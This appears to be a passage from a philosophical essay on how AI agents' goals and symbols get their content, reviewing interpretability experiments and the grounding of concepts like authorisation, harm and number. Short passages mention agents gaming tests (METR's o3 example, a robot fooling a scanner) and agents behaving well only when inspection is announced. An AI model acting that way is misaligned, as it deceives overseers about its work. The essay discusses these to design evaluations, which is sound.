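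### Which part of the agent has the goal

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in a language-model agent belongs to the base model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use extended over time. They think different parts may acquire content through different histories.

The words "flat 12" in the prompt refer to a flat only because people use them that way. The activations the model computes from those words are better candidates for having content of their own. But the parameters alone contain no goal of reaching flat 12, since nobody had asked for this delivery when training ended. So the goal probably belongs to the model and prompt together. Training explains what the symbols in the goal are about, while the prompt explains why the robot has this goal and not another.

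Some systems pass goals between separate modules. In *NavHarness* (2026), one module writes a short-term goal, such as heading for a yellow chair and then turning left, along with the visual evidence that would show it was complete. Another module chooses the movements. If a stairway appears unexpectedly, the first module writes a new goal of returning to the corridor. Similarly, in Google's Gemini Robotics 2, one model plans the steps and tracks progress, while another turns images and instructions into movement (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). An engineer can change one part at a time to find out which part determines the destination. If a robot sent to flat 12 still goes there with a new driving module, but goes to flat 14 when someone changes the planner's note to say flat 14, the destination depends on the note.

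### Goals from the prompt and goals from training

A goal in a prompt can get its content from words the model learned before deployment. Training on outcomes can also give an agent a goal without using words. This kind of goal remains when the prompt changes, and it may differ from anything a user asks for. An agent can have both kinds, and they can conflict.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goals in an agent's behaviour and activations. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with published parameters, so researchers can read and change its activations. At each step, the model received a complete grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the agent and the goal. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned in writing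 and then moved up, down, left or right.

The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence that the model was not following a simple rule such as always heading for one corner.

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent needed a key to open it. The agent reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, so collecting it was pointless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes with a key on one of them, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time.

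Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. But the prompt also included a section on collecting keys and opening doors, even when the grid had no door, so the prompt may have caused the behaviour. Deleting that section, or calling the key a pebble, would help distinguish the two explanations.

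### A map and a plan in the model's activations

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it began reasoning. A non-linear probe was right about 70% of the time overall. In 11 × 11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The non-linear probe found most goals, but it also labelled nearby squares as goals and often missed walls. But even in the largest grids, its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average.

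If the agent has a goal but an inaccurate map of the grid, some of its mistakes should be optimal moves on that map. On average, 82.5% of all moves were optimal on the decoded map. Among moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from a poor representation of the grid, not from the lack of a goal.

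The evidence that the agent acts on its own blurred map is weaker than it looks. If it did, and the probe read that map correctly, its moves should fit the decoded map better than the true grid. But 57.9% of moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with 86.9% on the true grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the fit is worse because choosing a single most likely position discards the model's uncertainty. When they accept several candidate positions, the fit improves and exceeds the fit to the true grid. Some of this improvement is automatic, though, because accepting more positions makes more moves count as correct. Chance may also explain part of the 57.9%, because two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid. The figure was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes.

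Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. From activations after reasoning, it got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning. It did poorly on longer sequences, getting five moves in a row right at most 7.3% of the time, from activations before reasoning. Guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some information about later moves, but not a detailed route. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. The model may keep less information about the grid once it has chosen a move.

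### Why reading a state does not show that the agent uses it

A probe can read information that never affects what an agent does. We could train a probe to read the colour of every door from the robot's camera images, even if colour made no difference to where the robot drove. A flexible probe may also compute the answer itself from simpler information. This is why Li and colleagues also edited Othello-GPT's activations and checked how its predicted moves changed.

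Arghal and colleagues copied activations between runs on pairs of 7 × 7 grids. The two grids in each pair differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. Copying a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers at once did. Copying every layer at the tokens that describe the grid is nearly the same as giving the model the other grid, so it doesn't identify any particular internal state as representing the goal.

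In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a clearer case of information that models don't use. They asked models to complete rhyming couplets. Probes on the activations at the line break could often predict the word that would end the second line, especially in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, despite the strong probe results. Those models relied instead on the activations at the first line's rhyming word. The main experiment used only five pairs of couplets, but the models differed by a wide margin.

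Several members of Arghal's group continued the grid experiments in Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They compared edits to GPT-OSS-20B's activations with edits to its written reasoning:

| Change | Action switched to the intended one |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with another action | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
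| Replace the activations of up to 12 final reasoning tokens, at the best layer | 20.8% |
| Add a sentence endorsing the second-choice action, when the model's eventual action has a probability of at least 95% | 62.5% |
| Add the same sentence, when that probability is below 70% | 100% |

The written reasoning had far more control over the action than the activations Okcu and colleagues edited, so it seems to help determine what the agent does and not just comment on it. But the decision also forms partly outside the text. When they forced the model to answer early, its preferred action had typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text explicitly committed to an action, the preference had nearly always settled beforehand.

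The model may still have an internal goal even though the edits failed. Okcu and colleagues chose the site because a probe there could predict how decided the model was, which is different from predicting where it was trying to go. They also acknowledge that the model may use the information at that site in ways their edits didn't affect.

The same study tried to separate a mistaken belief from a failure to act on a correct one. Its measure, the belief-action gap, is

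R = max E[g(result of a′)] − E[g(result of a)].

Here, a is the action the agent took, a′ ranges over the possible actions, and g estimates how much the agent values a situation. E is an average over the situations the agent might be in, weighted by its decoded beliefs. If our robot drives west, which has an expected value of 0.4, when driving east has an expected value of 0.9, then R is 0.5.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the decoded beliefs became less certain. But Okcu and colleagues had to infer the agent's values from its choices. Those values predicted only 29.2% of new choices before reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves, and 45.2% after reasoning. The gap may therefore partly reflect errors in the estimated values. Simpler evidence comes from three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its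 way but moved into it anyway.

### Experiments that changed a plan or a direction

In larger models, the best evidence of plans comes from writing rhyming verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. Given a first line that ended with "grab it", the model ended the second with "rabbit". An internal feature for "rabbit" controlled this rhyme. Changing the word the model was planning changed both the end of the line and the words leading up to it.

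Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning as having an internal state that causes the model both to produce a particular later word and to prepare for that word. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model needs to represent "accountant" in advance to choose "an" over "a". Setting the features for "accountant" to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the model had failed. On rhyming couplets, however, even the large Qwen models seldom planned far ahead.

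The "accountant" features seem to represent the word whether or not the model is planning to write it. This supports the view that a goal can get its content from a symbol that the system also uses in other ways. But the model can fulfil this plan by writing a word, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can represent a goal about the physical world.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a case closer to our robot, a model trained only on random routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. They found a set of activations, which they call a goal compass, that represents the direction from the current intersection to the destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the model followed it for 12 moves, typically to within about 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, the model still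 made legal turns but often failed to reach distant destinations.

The compass is necessary for pursuing the goal, but it works more like a belief about where the goal is. If the model's map or position is wrong, the compass reading should change while the destination stays the same. The symbol for the destination is therefore a better candidate for the goal itself.

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes related evidence from networks that play games. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, for example, researchers could read a network's actions about 50 steps ahead, and could change what it did next by editing its hidden state.

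Even a successful edit may push the model towards a certain output without changing the state it works from. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained models to keep track of a changing state as they read a series of moves. They altered the internal representation of the current state but left the written record unchanged. In two versions of the task, the main model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. This shows that the model was computing from the new state, not just repeating an answer supplied by the edit.

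Shih and colleagues also tested a common method that adds an averaged "steering" direction to the activations. In two language tasks, the edits that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the normal differences between prompts. Edits of a natural size had little effect. So the method could change the output without recreating the state the model normally uses.

We can apply the same standard to our robot. Suppose we edit a state we think represents flat 12 so that it represents flat 14. If the robot merely turns left instead of right, we may have changed only a movement. We have much better evidence that we changed its goal if the robot passes Ward's test and reaches flat 14 by whatever route is open.

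### Physical robots and software agents

Vision-language-action models, such as Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, take images and an instruction and produce robot movements. Training such a model can select for internal states that help the robot succeed at physical tasks.

Many of these robots, though, learn mainly by imitation. Physical Intelligence says that many recent successes in robot learning used only human demonstrations. This training scores a robot on how well it matches a person's movements, whether or not the parcel arrives. The connection between movements and deliveries still depends on the person, who chose movements that worked. *π∗0.6* (2025) adds human corrections and learning from the robot's own attempts, which more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved the failures on some of the hardest tasks. Adding these gives better reason to think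 that selection favoured states because of what they achieved.

Imitation learning can leave it unclear which outcome a robot is pursuing. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, describe a robot policy that had learned to put a can of soup in a basket. When they moved the basket five centimetres, the policy dropped the soup on the floor. If the basket always stood in about the same place during training, the demonstrations fitted the goals "in the basket" and "at this spot" equally well. This is a disjunction problem like the one in CoinRun, where the alternative goal was the end of the level.

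Grant and colleagues also recorded activations while π0.5 performed one task, then inserted them while it faced a different scene. In 99.6% of episodes, the robot followed the path of the first task. In a similar test on a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. The arm released at the old position in all 50 trials, sometimes after picking up the wrong block and sometimes after closing on nothing. They conclude that the activations encode movements to fixed coordinates. But in the simulated test, they overwrote late layers of the part of the model that generates movements, at every step. This may have just replayed the movements, which would make the result weak evidence about how other parts of the model represent the task. The test with the moved basket is better evidence because the model ran as usual.

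Success also does not show that the goal came from the instruction. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded on 99.2% of attempts in one group of tasks with the instruction and still succeeded on 96% with an empty one. In a different group, its success fell from 98.8% to 12%. The scenes in the first group probably indicated what to do, so the model hardly needed the instruction.

Small edits to activations can also control these robots. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed features of movement such as speed. These features reveal little about a goal, because a robot can deliver a parcel quickly or slowly. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) kept selected measurements within set limits while π0.5 continued its task. According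 to Grant and colleagues, that method could also change which object the robot chose, which is more direct evidence about its goal.

Developers often train a coding agent by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding it when its program passes automatic tests. This selects for outcomes more directly than imitation does, even though the agent has no body. But the program and the test usually run on the same kind of computer, and sometimes the agent can read or change both. METR's o3 example showed how easily an agent can get a good score without writing a good program. A delivery robot can't move a parcel by editing a database, although it could fool the scanner. An evaluator should therefore be especially suspicious that a robot trained by imitation has learned fixed places and movements, but for a software agent, the more pressing possibility is that it has learned to pursue test scores.

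### Tests of what a goal tracks

To find out which outcome a goal tracks, an evaluator has to separate outcomes that usually occur together:

| What to vary | What the test separates | Example with the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| The target's usual place | A particular target and a fixed location | Move the delivery box across the corridor |
| The target's appearance | An object and anything that looks like it | Put a picture of the box on the wall |
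| The instruction | A goal from the prompt and a habit from training | Ask the robot to keep the parcel |
| The record | A delivery and a scanner reading | Make the scanner miss a delivered parcel |
| The means | An outcome and a routine | Block the usual route, or let someone else deliver the parcel first |
| The robot's information | A different goal and a mistaken belief | Tell the robot that the scanner is faulty |
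| The chance of inspection | A delivery and a person's approval | Compare announced checks with secret ones |

*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) gives a good example of the first test. A system had to move a pusher to a zone of the colour named in a sentence. The researchers swapped two zones so that the wrong colour occupied the target's usual place. In 300 episodes the system never ended at the wrong zone. It succeeded 252 times, compared with 253 without the swap, so it was following the colour rather than the usual location.

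The evaluator also needs to know that the agent could have achieved either outcome. If the robot never finds the moved delivery box, it may be trying to reach the old location, or it may be unable to recognise the box from a new angle. Asking it to point to the box would help distinguish these explanations. Secret checks matter because, as Arghal and colleagues note, a system with a different goal might still behave well when that is useful to it. Such checks can reveal the different goal only if the agent doesn't recognise them.

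Evaluators can test only the alternatives they think of. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may not match human concepts at all, because its training differs so much from human experience. The robot's goal might track an unnamed mixture of a parcel's position, the lighting and the dispatcher's wording. A probe that sorts situations only into "delivered" and "not delivered" would still output one of those labels, however poorly they fitted.

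## Abstract concepts such as ownership, harm and things that do not exist

Most tests of a robot's goal compare outcomes that an evaluator can tell apart by looking, such as a parcel in the right box and a parcel in the wrong one. This doesn't work for the robot's rule about authorised deliveries, because an authorised delivery can look exactly like an unauthorised one. The coverage claim implies that if the symbol "authorised" means anything to the robot, it gets its meaning from causal interaction or consists of symbols that do.

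Researchers used to call a concept abstract if nobody can see, touch or otherwise sense what it stands for. *What we mean when we say semantic* (2024), a glossary that a group of experts voted on, prefers to define abstract concepts as those that people understand mainly through language, with some help from emotion and introspection. To test the coverage claim, it is more useful to sort the hard cases by what is missing from our causal contact with them:

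| Kind of concept | Examples | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Things known only through instruments | Quarks | Direct contact, since people see only the instruments' readings |
| Things that do not exist | Unicorns, the planet Vulcan | Any contact at all |
| Social facts | Ownership, authorisation | A physical difference, since a bicycle looks the same before and after its sale |
| Evaluative concepts | Harm, fairness | An agreed standard, since people can see the same events and judge them differently |

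Quarks are the easiest of these cases for a causal theory to explain, because they affect detectors and physicists can change an experiment and see what happens. We still have to explain why "quark" refers to quarks and not to detector readings, but we also have to explain why "door" refers to doors and not to camera images.

The name "Vulcan" is harder to ground in causal interaction, because the planet it was meant to name does not exist. In 1846 astronomers discovered Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. General relativity later explained the orbit without such a planet. If a symbol meant whatever caused people to use it, "Vulcan" might refer to the oddity in Mercury's orbit, and Le Verrier would have been right that Vulcan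 existed. But "Vulcan" has no referent, though it does have content, because we know what would have made Le Verrier's claim true.

One reply, suggested by Harnad's account of "zebra", is that "Vulcan" could mean a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury, with each part of that description grounded in things that exist. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, take this idea further in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014) with the "peekaboo-unicorn", a one-horned horse that vanishes whenever anyone points their senses or an instrument at it. Nobody could learn this word from examples, but they hold that its definition is as well grounded as that of "apple". This seems right, and it shows that a symbol can be meaningful without causal contact with what it describes. Whether the reply also works for "authorised" depends on which words must get their meaning without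 a definition.

### How few words a dictionary needs

Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008), in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, gave an exact way to ask this. Suppose someone already knows the words in a set U. They can learn any word whose definition uses only words in U, which gives them the larger set

R(U) = U ∪ {w : every word in the definition of w is in U}.

They can then repeat the step with the larger set. If they eventually reach every word in the dictionary, U is a grounding set.

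The 2008 paper illustrates this with a dictionary of 15 words. A reader who knows only "bad", "light", "not", "or" and "thing" can first learn "good" (not bad) and "dark" (not light), then "eatable" (good) and "color" (dark or light), then "fruit" (eatable thing) and "red" (dark color), and finally "apple" (red fruit). No smaller set would be enough. Blondin Massé and colleagues prove that a grounding set must contain at least one word from every circle of definitions. In this dictionary, "good" and "bad" define each other, "dark" and "light" do too, and "not", "or" and "thing" are each defined by themselves, which makes five separate circles.

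For real dictionaries, the researchers first removed every word that no definition uses, then every word used only to define those, and so on. About a tenth of each dictionary remained, which they call its Kernel. They then searched the Kernel for the smallest grounding set. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues report these results for four English dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
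|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

Finding the smallest set of words that can define all the others in a dictionary takes so much computation that, for WordNet and Webster, several days of computing produced sets that were only close to the smallest possible. Those sets still contained less than 2% of the words. Each dictionary also has a vast number of equally small sets, so no particular list of words is essential.

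Grounding words do not necessarily name things that a child could point to. The Core, which makes up most of the Kernel, supplied between 51% and 84% of the words in the smallest grounding sets, yet Core words are no more concrete on average than the 90% of words outside the Kernel. The more concrete words come from the rest of the Kernel. On average, people learn Kernel words earlier than other words and use them more often. The differences in concreteness, age of learning and frequency are all fairly small.

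The result about circles makes social words a problem for the coverage claim. If a dictionary defines "own" as "have something that belongs to you" and "belong" as "be owned by", one of the two words must get its meaning without a definition. A lexicographer could avoid this circle by defining ownership as a right to control something, but "right" probably leads to "allowed", "allowed" to "permission", and "permission" back to "right". The dictionary studies show that a few hundred words are enough to define the rest, but not that people could learn those few hundred by sensing and acting alone.

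The method also greatly simplifies definitions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the most common meanings, ignored word order, and left out function words such as "if" and "his". "Debtor" and "creditor" could then have the same definition, since both involve one person owing another money. The researchers also think it almost certainly false that people learn one small set of words from experience and all the others from definitions. They expect people to keep learning words in both ways throughout life.

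### Learning from a description

If definitions can pass on grounding, a learner should be able to use a category it knows only from a description. Cangelosi and Harnad tested this in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil* with simulated foragers that search a grid for mushrooms. A forager should eat mushrooms with spotted tops and mark the location of those with dark stalks. If a mushroom has both features, the forager should also return to it later. The mushrooms' three other features don't matter.

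Each forager was a small neural network. For 200 generations, the foragers learned to eat and mark by trial and error, and the 20 most successful in each generation produced the next 100. The foragers also made a call for each action. Cangelosi and Harnad then taught them to return to the right mushrooms in one of two ways. One group kept learning from the mushrooms' features. The other received no information about the features and had to learn from the calls for "eat" and "mark".

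After ten more generations, the best foragers in the group that learned from calls returned correctly to an average of 54.7 mushrooms, compared with 44.1 in the group that learned from features. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of both kinds of learner, those that learned from calls took over the population in fewer than ten generations.

The experiment shows that symbols learned by trial and error can help a system learn a new category. It is weaker evidence that description can replace experience, because both groups were corrected when they made mistakes about returning. The calls were probably also easier to learn from, since they left out the three features that didn't matter. The foragers could also have learned the new category by looking, as the other group did. In a companion simulation by Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, networks learned the more abstract category "symmetric"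 either from examples or from a description, but symmetry is also visible. Neither simulation included anything like authorisation, where an authorised case and an unauthorised one can look exactly the same.

### Concepts without exact definitions

The mushrooms worth returning to are exactly those with a spotted top and a dark stalk. Few ordinary concepts can be defined so exactly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on concepts, philosophers have produced very few successful definitions and none that is uncontroversial. For example, they long defined knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose a resident reads the correct time from a clot that, unknown to them, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The resident's belief about the time is true and justified, but most philosophers would deny that it is knowledge. Since Edmund Gettier published cases of this type in 1963,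 nobody has found a replacement definition that philosophers generally accept.

Blondin Massé and colleagues accept that definitions rarely give exact conditions, and think they need only be close enough for most people to use the word. That is reasonable for a dictionary, but if a definition is only approximate, something else has to determine what the word refers to. Their small dictionary defines both "apple" and "tomato" as "red fruit", so a reader who had learned every word in it still couldn't tell which of the two words referred to apples.

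A defender of the coverage claim could drop definitions and keep composition. On the prototype theory, something is a fruit if it has enough of the features typical of fruit, and no single feature is necessary. This helps with "fruit", but not with concepts that depend on more than typical features. Even children say that a dog remains a dog after surgery has made it look like a raccoon. Similarly, a delivery with a signed form, a sender the resident knows and a friendly note is still unauthorised if somebody forged the signature.

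A description can also pick out the wrong thing. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined that a man called Schmitt really made the discovery, and that Gödel killed him and published the work as his own. If "Gödel" meant "the discoverer of incompleteness", people using the name would be talking about Schmitt. Most philosophers think they would still be talking about Gödel and saying something false about him.

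### Deferring to other people

On Kripke's externalist explanation, "Gödel" refers to Gödel because of the name's history, and "Peano" refers to Peano for the same reason. Hilary Putnam applied the idea to kinds of thing. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still use "elm" to refer to elms because other people can tell them apart. Philosophers call this deference. A speaker who defers uses a word to mean whatever it means in the community, even if their own understanding is incomplete or mistaken.

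There is some evidence that people rely on others more for abstract concepts than for concrete ones. In *Abstract concepts in interaction*, Fini, Era and colleagues (2021) asked 21 women to guess concepts from pictures, such as "muscle" from a picture of a bodybuilder and "freedom" from one of someone running on grass. Participants who were stuck could ask another person for up to six hints. The researchers measured need for help by dividing the average number of hints by the participant's accuracy. The average was 2.82 for abstract concepts and 1.18 for concrete ones. Participants also rated their need for help at 75 out of 100 for abstract concepts and 39 for concrete ones.

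Fini and colleagues think that people sense the limits of their knowledge of abstract concepts and prepare to consult others who know more. However, freedom is harder to recognise in a picture than a muscle is, and the researchers accept that this difficulty explains much of the result. They ask whether a difficult but concrete concept such as "atom" would have the same effect. The participants also presumably knew what "freedom" meant and needed help only to guess the answer, which is different from deferring to others about its meaning. In Bîclea and Cosmoiu (2026), *Processing abstract concepts through interaction*, conversations about abstract concepts contained more questions and more expressions of uncertainty. That is closer to deference, although people also ask questions about things they understand well.

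Deferring to experts works for a word like "quark" because physicists can investigate quarks. It also allows the robot's symbol "elm" to refer to elms even if its own detector confuses them with beeches. But deference doesn't explain how the experts' own words get their meaning, and the explanation is different for ownership. A botanist can find out whether a tree is an elm but can't make it one by deciding so, whereas a court's divorce ruling can make one person the owner of a car that belonged to the other the day before.

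### Facts that people make true

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that a person could have a concept by appreciating its role, without knowing its definition. Much of the role of a social concept such as ownership lies in what people do. Someone who understands ownership knows that an owner may sell or lend a bicycle and that other people need permission to ride it. These activities reveal who owns the bicycle, but ownership also depends on them, because nobody would own anything if nobody ever respected, transferred or enforced ownership.

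John Searle, in later work on social facts, summed up the rules behind them as "X counts as Y in context C". In our building, a registered tenant's "yes" in the delivery app might count as authorisation. The robot can detect an app message, but the rule still depends on a social status, that of being a registered tenant. The rule also can't be the whole meaning of "authorised", because the residents could decide next week that permission has to come from the building manager. That would change what counts as authorisation in the building without changing what the word means.

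A system can take part in a practice without having the concept behind it. A vending machine takes part in sales: when it accepts a coin and drops a can, the can becomes the buyer's. But nobody thinks the machine has a symbol for ownership. It does the same thing for a thief with a stolen coin, and it can't use the can's change of ownership for anything else. A better candidate would be a system that uses an internal state in many parts of the practice, such as when it refuses a buyer who has no right to the money or gives a refund to the right person.

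A second experiment suggests that other people's presence affects how people handle social words. In *The impact of social interaction on abstract concepts*, Goriachun, Mirault and colleagues (2026) had 60 French speakers sort 100 nouns. Half of the nouns were social, split evenly between abstract ones, such as "culture", and concrete ones, such as "neighbour". Twenty people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, facing each other but not speaking. After each word, each pair saw whether their answers matched.

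When participants sorted social words from nonsocial ones, pairs were faster and more accurate with abstract social words than with concrete social words. People working alone showed no such difference. But when participants sorted abstract words from concrete ones, people in pairs made more mistakes with abstract social words than people working alone. Most of these mistakes came from the 17 participants who looked at their partners most. They were right about these words only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for the others.

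Goriachun and colleagues suggest that having a partner brought social situations to mind and made words like "culture" seem less abstract, which fits the idea that people understand such words partly through social life. However, the researchers waited until after the experiment to group participants by how often they had looked at their partners, and people may have looked up because they were already unsure of the answer. Yao, Chai and He (2025), in *The Flexible Role of Social Experience in the Processing of Abstract Concepts*, found a less general effect in 41 students, who recognised negative abstract words faster if the words were strongly social but showed no such difference for neutral words. None of these experiments tested what the words refer to. People might think of social situations when they read "ownership" even if something else gave the word its meaning.

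### Why harm is different from authorisation

Practice explains authorisation better than it explains harm. If every resident agreed that a tenant's "yes" was not enough to authorise a delivery, it would not be. But they could all agree that parcels on the wheelchair ramp harm nobody and still be wrong, if the parcels kept someone from leaving the building. Everyone can be wrong about harm, just as everyone can be wrong about whether a tree is an elm. But botanists have agreed tests for elms, while people who agree on all the physical facts of a case can still disagree about whether someone was harmed.

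Composition doesn't clearly help to ground "harm". We could define harming someone as leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and an agent can learn from interventions what would otherwise have happened. But if the robot breaks a vase that a falling shelf would have smashed a second later, the owner ends up no worse off, although it is natural to say that the robot harmed them. The definition also relies on "worse off", another evaluative term, so it may be circular in the same way as defining "own" in terms of "belong".

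Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues suggest that people could learn even "goodness" directly, from examples of what is good and what is not. This would work for the clearer cases of harm, such as burns and broken bones. But somebody has to choose and label the examples. If the teacher never notices a certain kind of harm, such as a neighbour reading a letter that the robot left at the wrong flat, the examples fit "harm" and "what the teacher objects to" equally well. A learner could try to separate the two by showing people what they missed, asking them to reconsider, and giving more weight to the judgements they still hold. Even then, people's considered judgements might conflict, and it would remain unclear whether "harm" in their models corresponds to any one thing (the pointers problem).

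### What feedback could teach the robot about authorisation

Authorisation depends on who gave a sign of permission and whether they had the right to give it, so it can't be identified with any single reading of the robot's sensors. The same "yes" in the app could come from the tenant, from a thief with the tenant's phone, or from a tenant who moved out last month. A tenant could also give permission with a message, a nod or a standing instruction. The robot can learn which of these signs usually go with permission, but none of them guarantees it.

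Suppose the robot makes 1,000 deliveries, of which 100 are unauthorised, and the engineers reward every delivery that brings no complaint. Residents complain about 60 of the unauthorised deliveries. The other 40 go to people who are on holiday or don't notice, so the robot earns the same reward for these as for authorised ones. Training would teach the robot to avoid deliveries likely to cause complaints, but it might also teach it that it doesn't need permission when a resident is away.

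The engineers could instead check each delivery against the manager's records. The robot would then lose reward for all 100, if the records were right. But the records raise the same problem as the delivery scanner, so someone would also have to investigate forged and mistaken entries and correct the rewards.

A rule change would better test whether the robot has learned more than the signs. Suppose the residents vote that, from Monday, a tenant's permission lasts for only one day. The robot's past rewards all favour accepting a "yes" from last week. If it has learned only which signs avoid penalties, it will keep accepting old messages until new penalties retrain it. If it represents authorisation as something that depends on the residents' rules, it can read a notice of the new rule and change its behaviour on Monday. A robot built on a language model could probably do this already, because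 people write a great deal about rules and permissions. Its symbol for authorisation would then depend partly on the practice of the people who wrote that text and partly on its own dealings with the residents.

The robot would have good reason to ask for permission as well as look for signs of it. It could tell the tenant what it was about to deliver, wait for an answer, stop if the tenant changed their mind, and give the manager a record of who had agreed. This is two-way causal interaction with people, not with an object called authorisation. Asking can also change whether a delivery is authorised. If a tenant's twelve-year-old says "yes", there may be no rule about whether that counts, and more feedback from old deliveries can't supply an answer that nobody has given. If the robot then asks the manager and the manager agrees, their exchange makes the delivery authorised.

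## Whether causal contact can single out numbers and functions

People can change what is authorised, but nothing that a robot or a person does can change the number three. Yet the robot keeps a count of the parcels it has left, and its program adds and subtracts. A short argument concludes that causal interaction can't ground the symbols it uses to do this:

1. Causal interaction gives a symbol its referent only if the referent takes part in the interaction.
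2. Numbers are abstract, meaning that they have no location in space or time. So are functions such as addition, which assigns the number 5 to the pair 2 and 3.
3. Abstract objects don't cause anything, and nothing changes them.
4. Therefore, symbols for numbers and functions don't get their referents from causal interaction.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the coverage claim has to reject a premise or show that number symbols are made up of simpler symbols that have causal grounding.

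### From knowledge to reference

The argument derives from Benacerraf's *Mathematical Truth* (1973), which was mainly about knowledge. Benacerraf compared the sentences "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17". (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14.) The sentences seem to have the same form, so if certain cities make the first true, certain numbers should make the second true.

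But Benacerraf also held that knowledge requires a causal connection to the facts. In his example, Hermione knows that she is holding a truffle partly because the fact that it is a truffle helps explain her belief. A number can't help explain a belief in this way, so the natural account of mathematical truth seems to make mathematical knowledge impossible. Benacerraf agreed that this knowledge is easy to explain if it comes from proofs, which people can write down and check, but he objected that this explanation leaves out why a proved statement should be true of numbers.

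Benacerraf mentioned in passing that he also believed in a causal theory of reference. Tait (1986) describes an "even stronger argument" based on such a theory, which concludes that we can't meaningfully refer to numbers at all. If nobody can refer to 91, then nobody can know anything about it or even have a false belief about it, such as that it is prime (91 = 7 × 13).

Most philosophers have since given up Benacerraf's causal condition on knowledge, which weakens his original argument. This doesn't help a defender of the coverage claim, who already accepts a causal condition on reference. It is very hard to believe that "91" refers to nothing, and anyone who argues that it does has to use number words. It is more reasonable to conclude that some symbols get their referents without causal contact.

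### "Not" and "all"

The defender might try to build number symbols out of simpler ones. In an earlier paper, *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965), Benacerraf pointed out that number words work much like "all" and "some". In "There are seventeen lions in the zoo", the word "seventeen" doesn't describe any of the lions. Logicians can express such sentences without naming a number. For example, "There are exactly two parcels" becomes

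∃x ∃y (x is a parcel, y is a parcel, x ≠ y, and ∀z (if z is a parcel, then z = x or z = y)).

The robot could represent that there are exactly two parcels without a symbol that refers to the number two. It could represent that there is a parcel and another parcel, and that every parcel is one of those two.

But the translation relies on logical words, which raise the same problem. "Not" stands for a function that swaps truth and falsehood, which is as abstract as addition. A closed door can cause a "not open" state in the robot, but the robot also uses "not" in "not authorised" and "not delivered", and these states have no common cause that could be the referent of "not". The robot can detect each parcel on its trolley, but "these are all the parcels" also implies that there are no others anywhere, which it can't observe. An engineer can program the robot to use "not" and "all" correctly,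 but can't do this by putting it in causal contact with negation.

The translation also works only for sentences that use numbers to count things. "91 is not prime" is about 91 itself, and to replace it with a sentence about 91 parcels, we would have to explain which facts about parcels would make it true.

### Collections of three things

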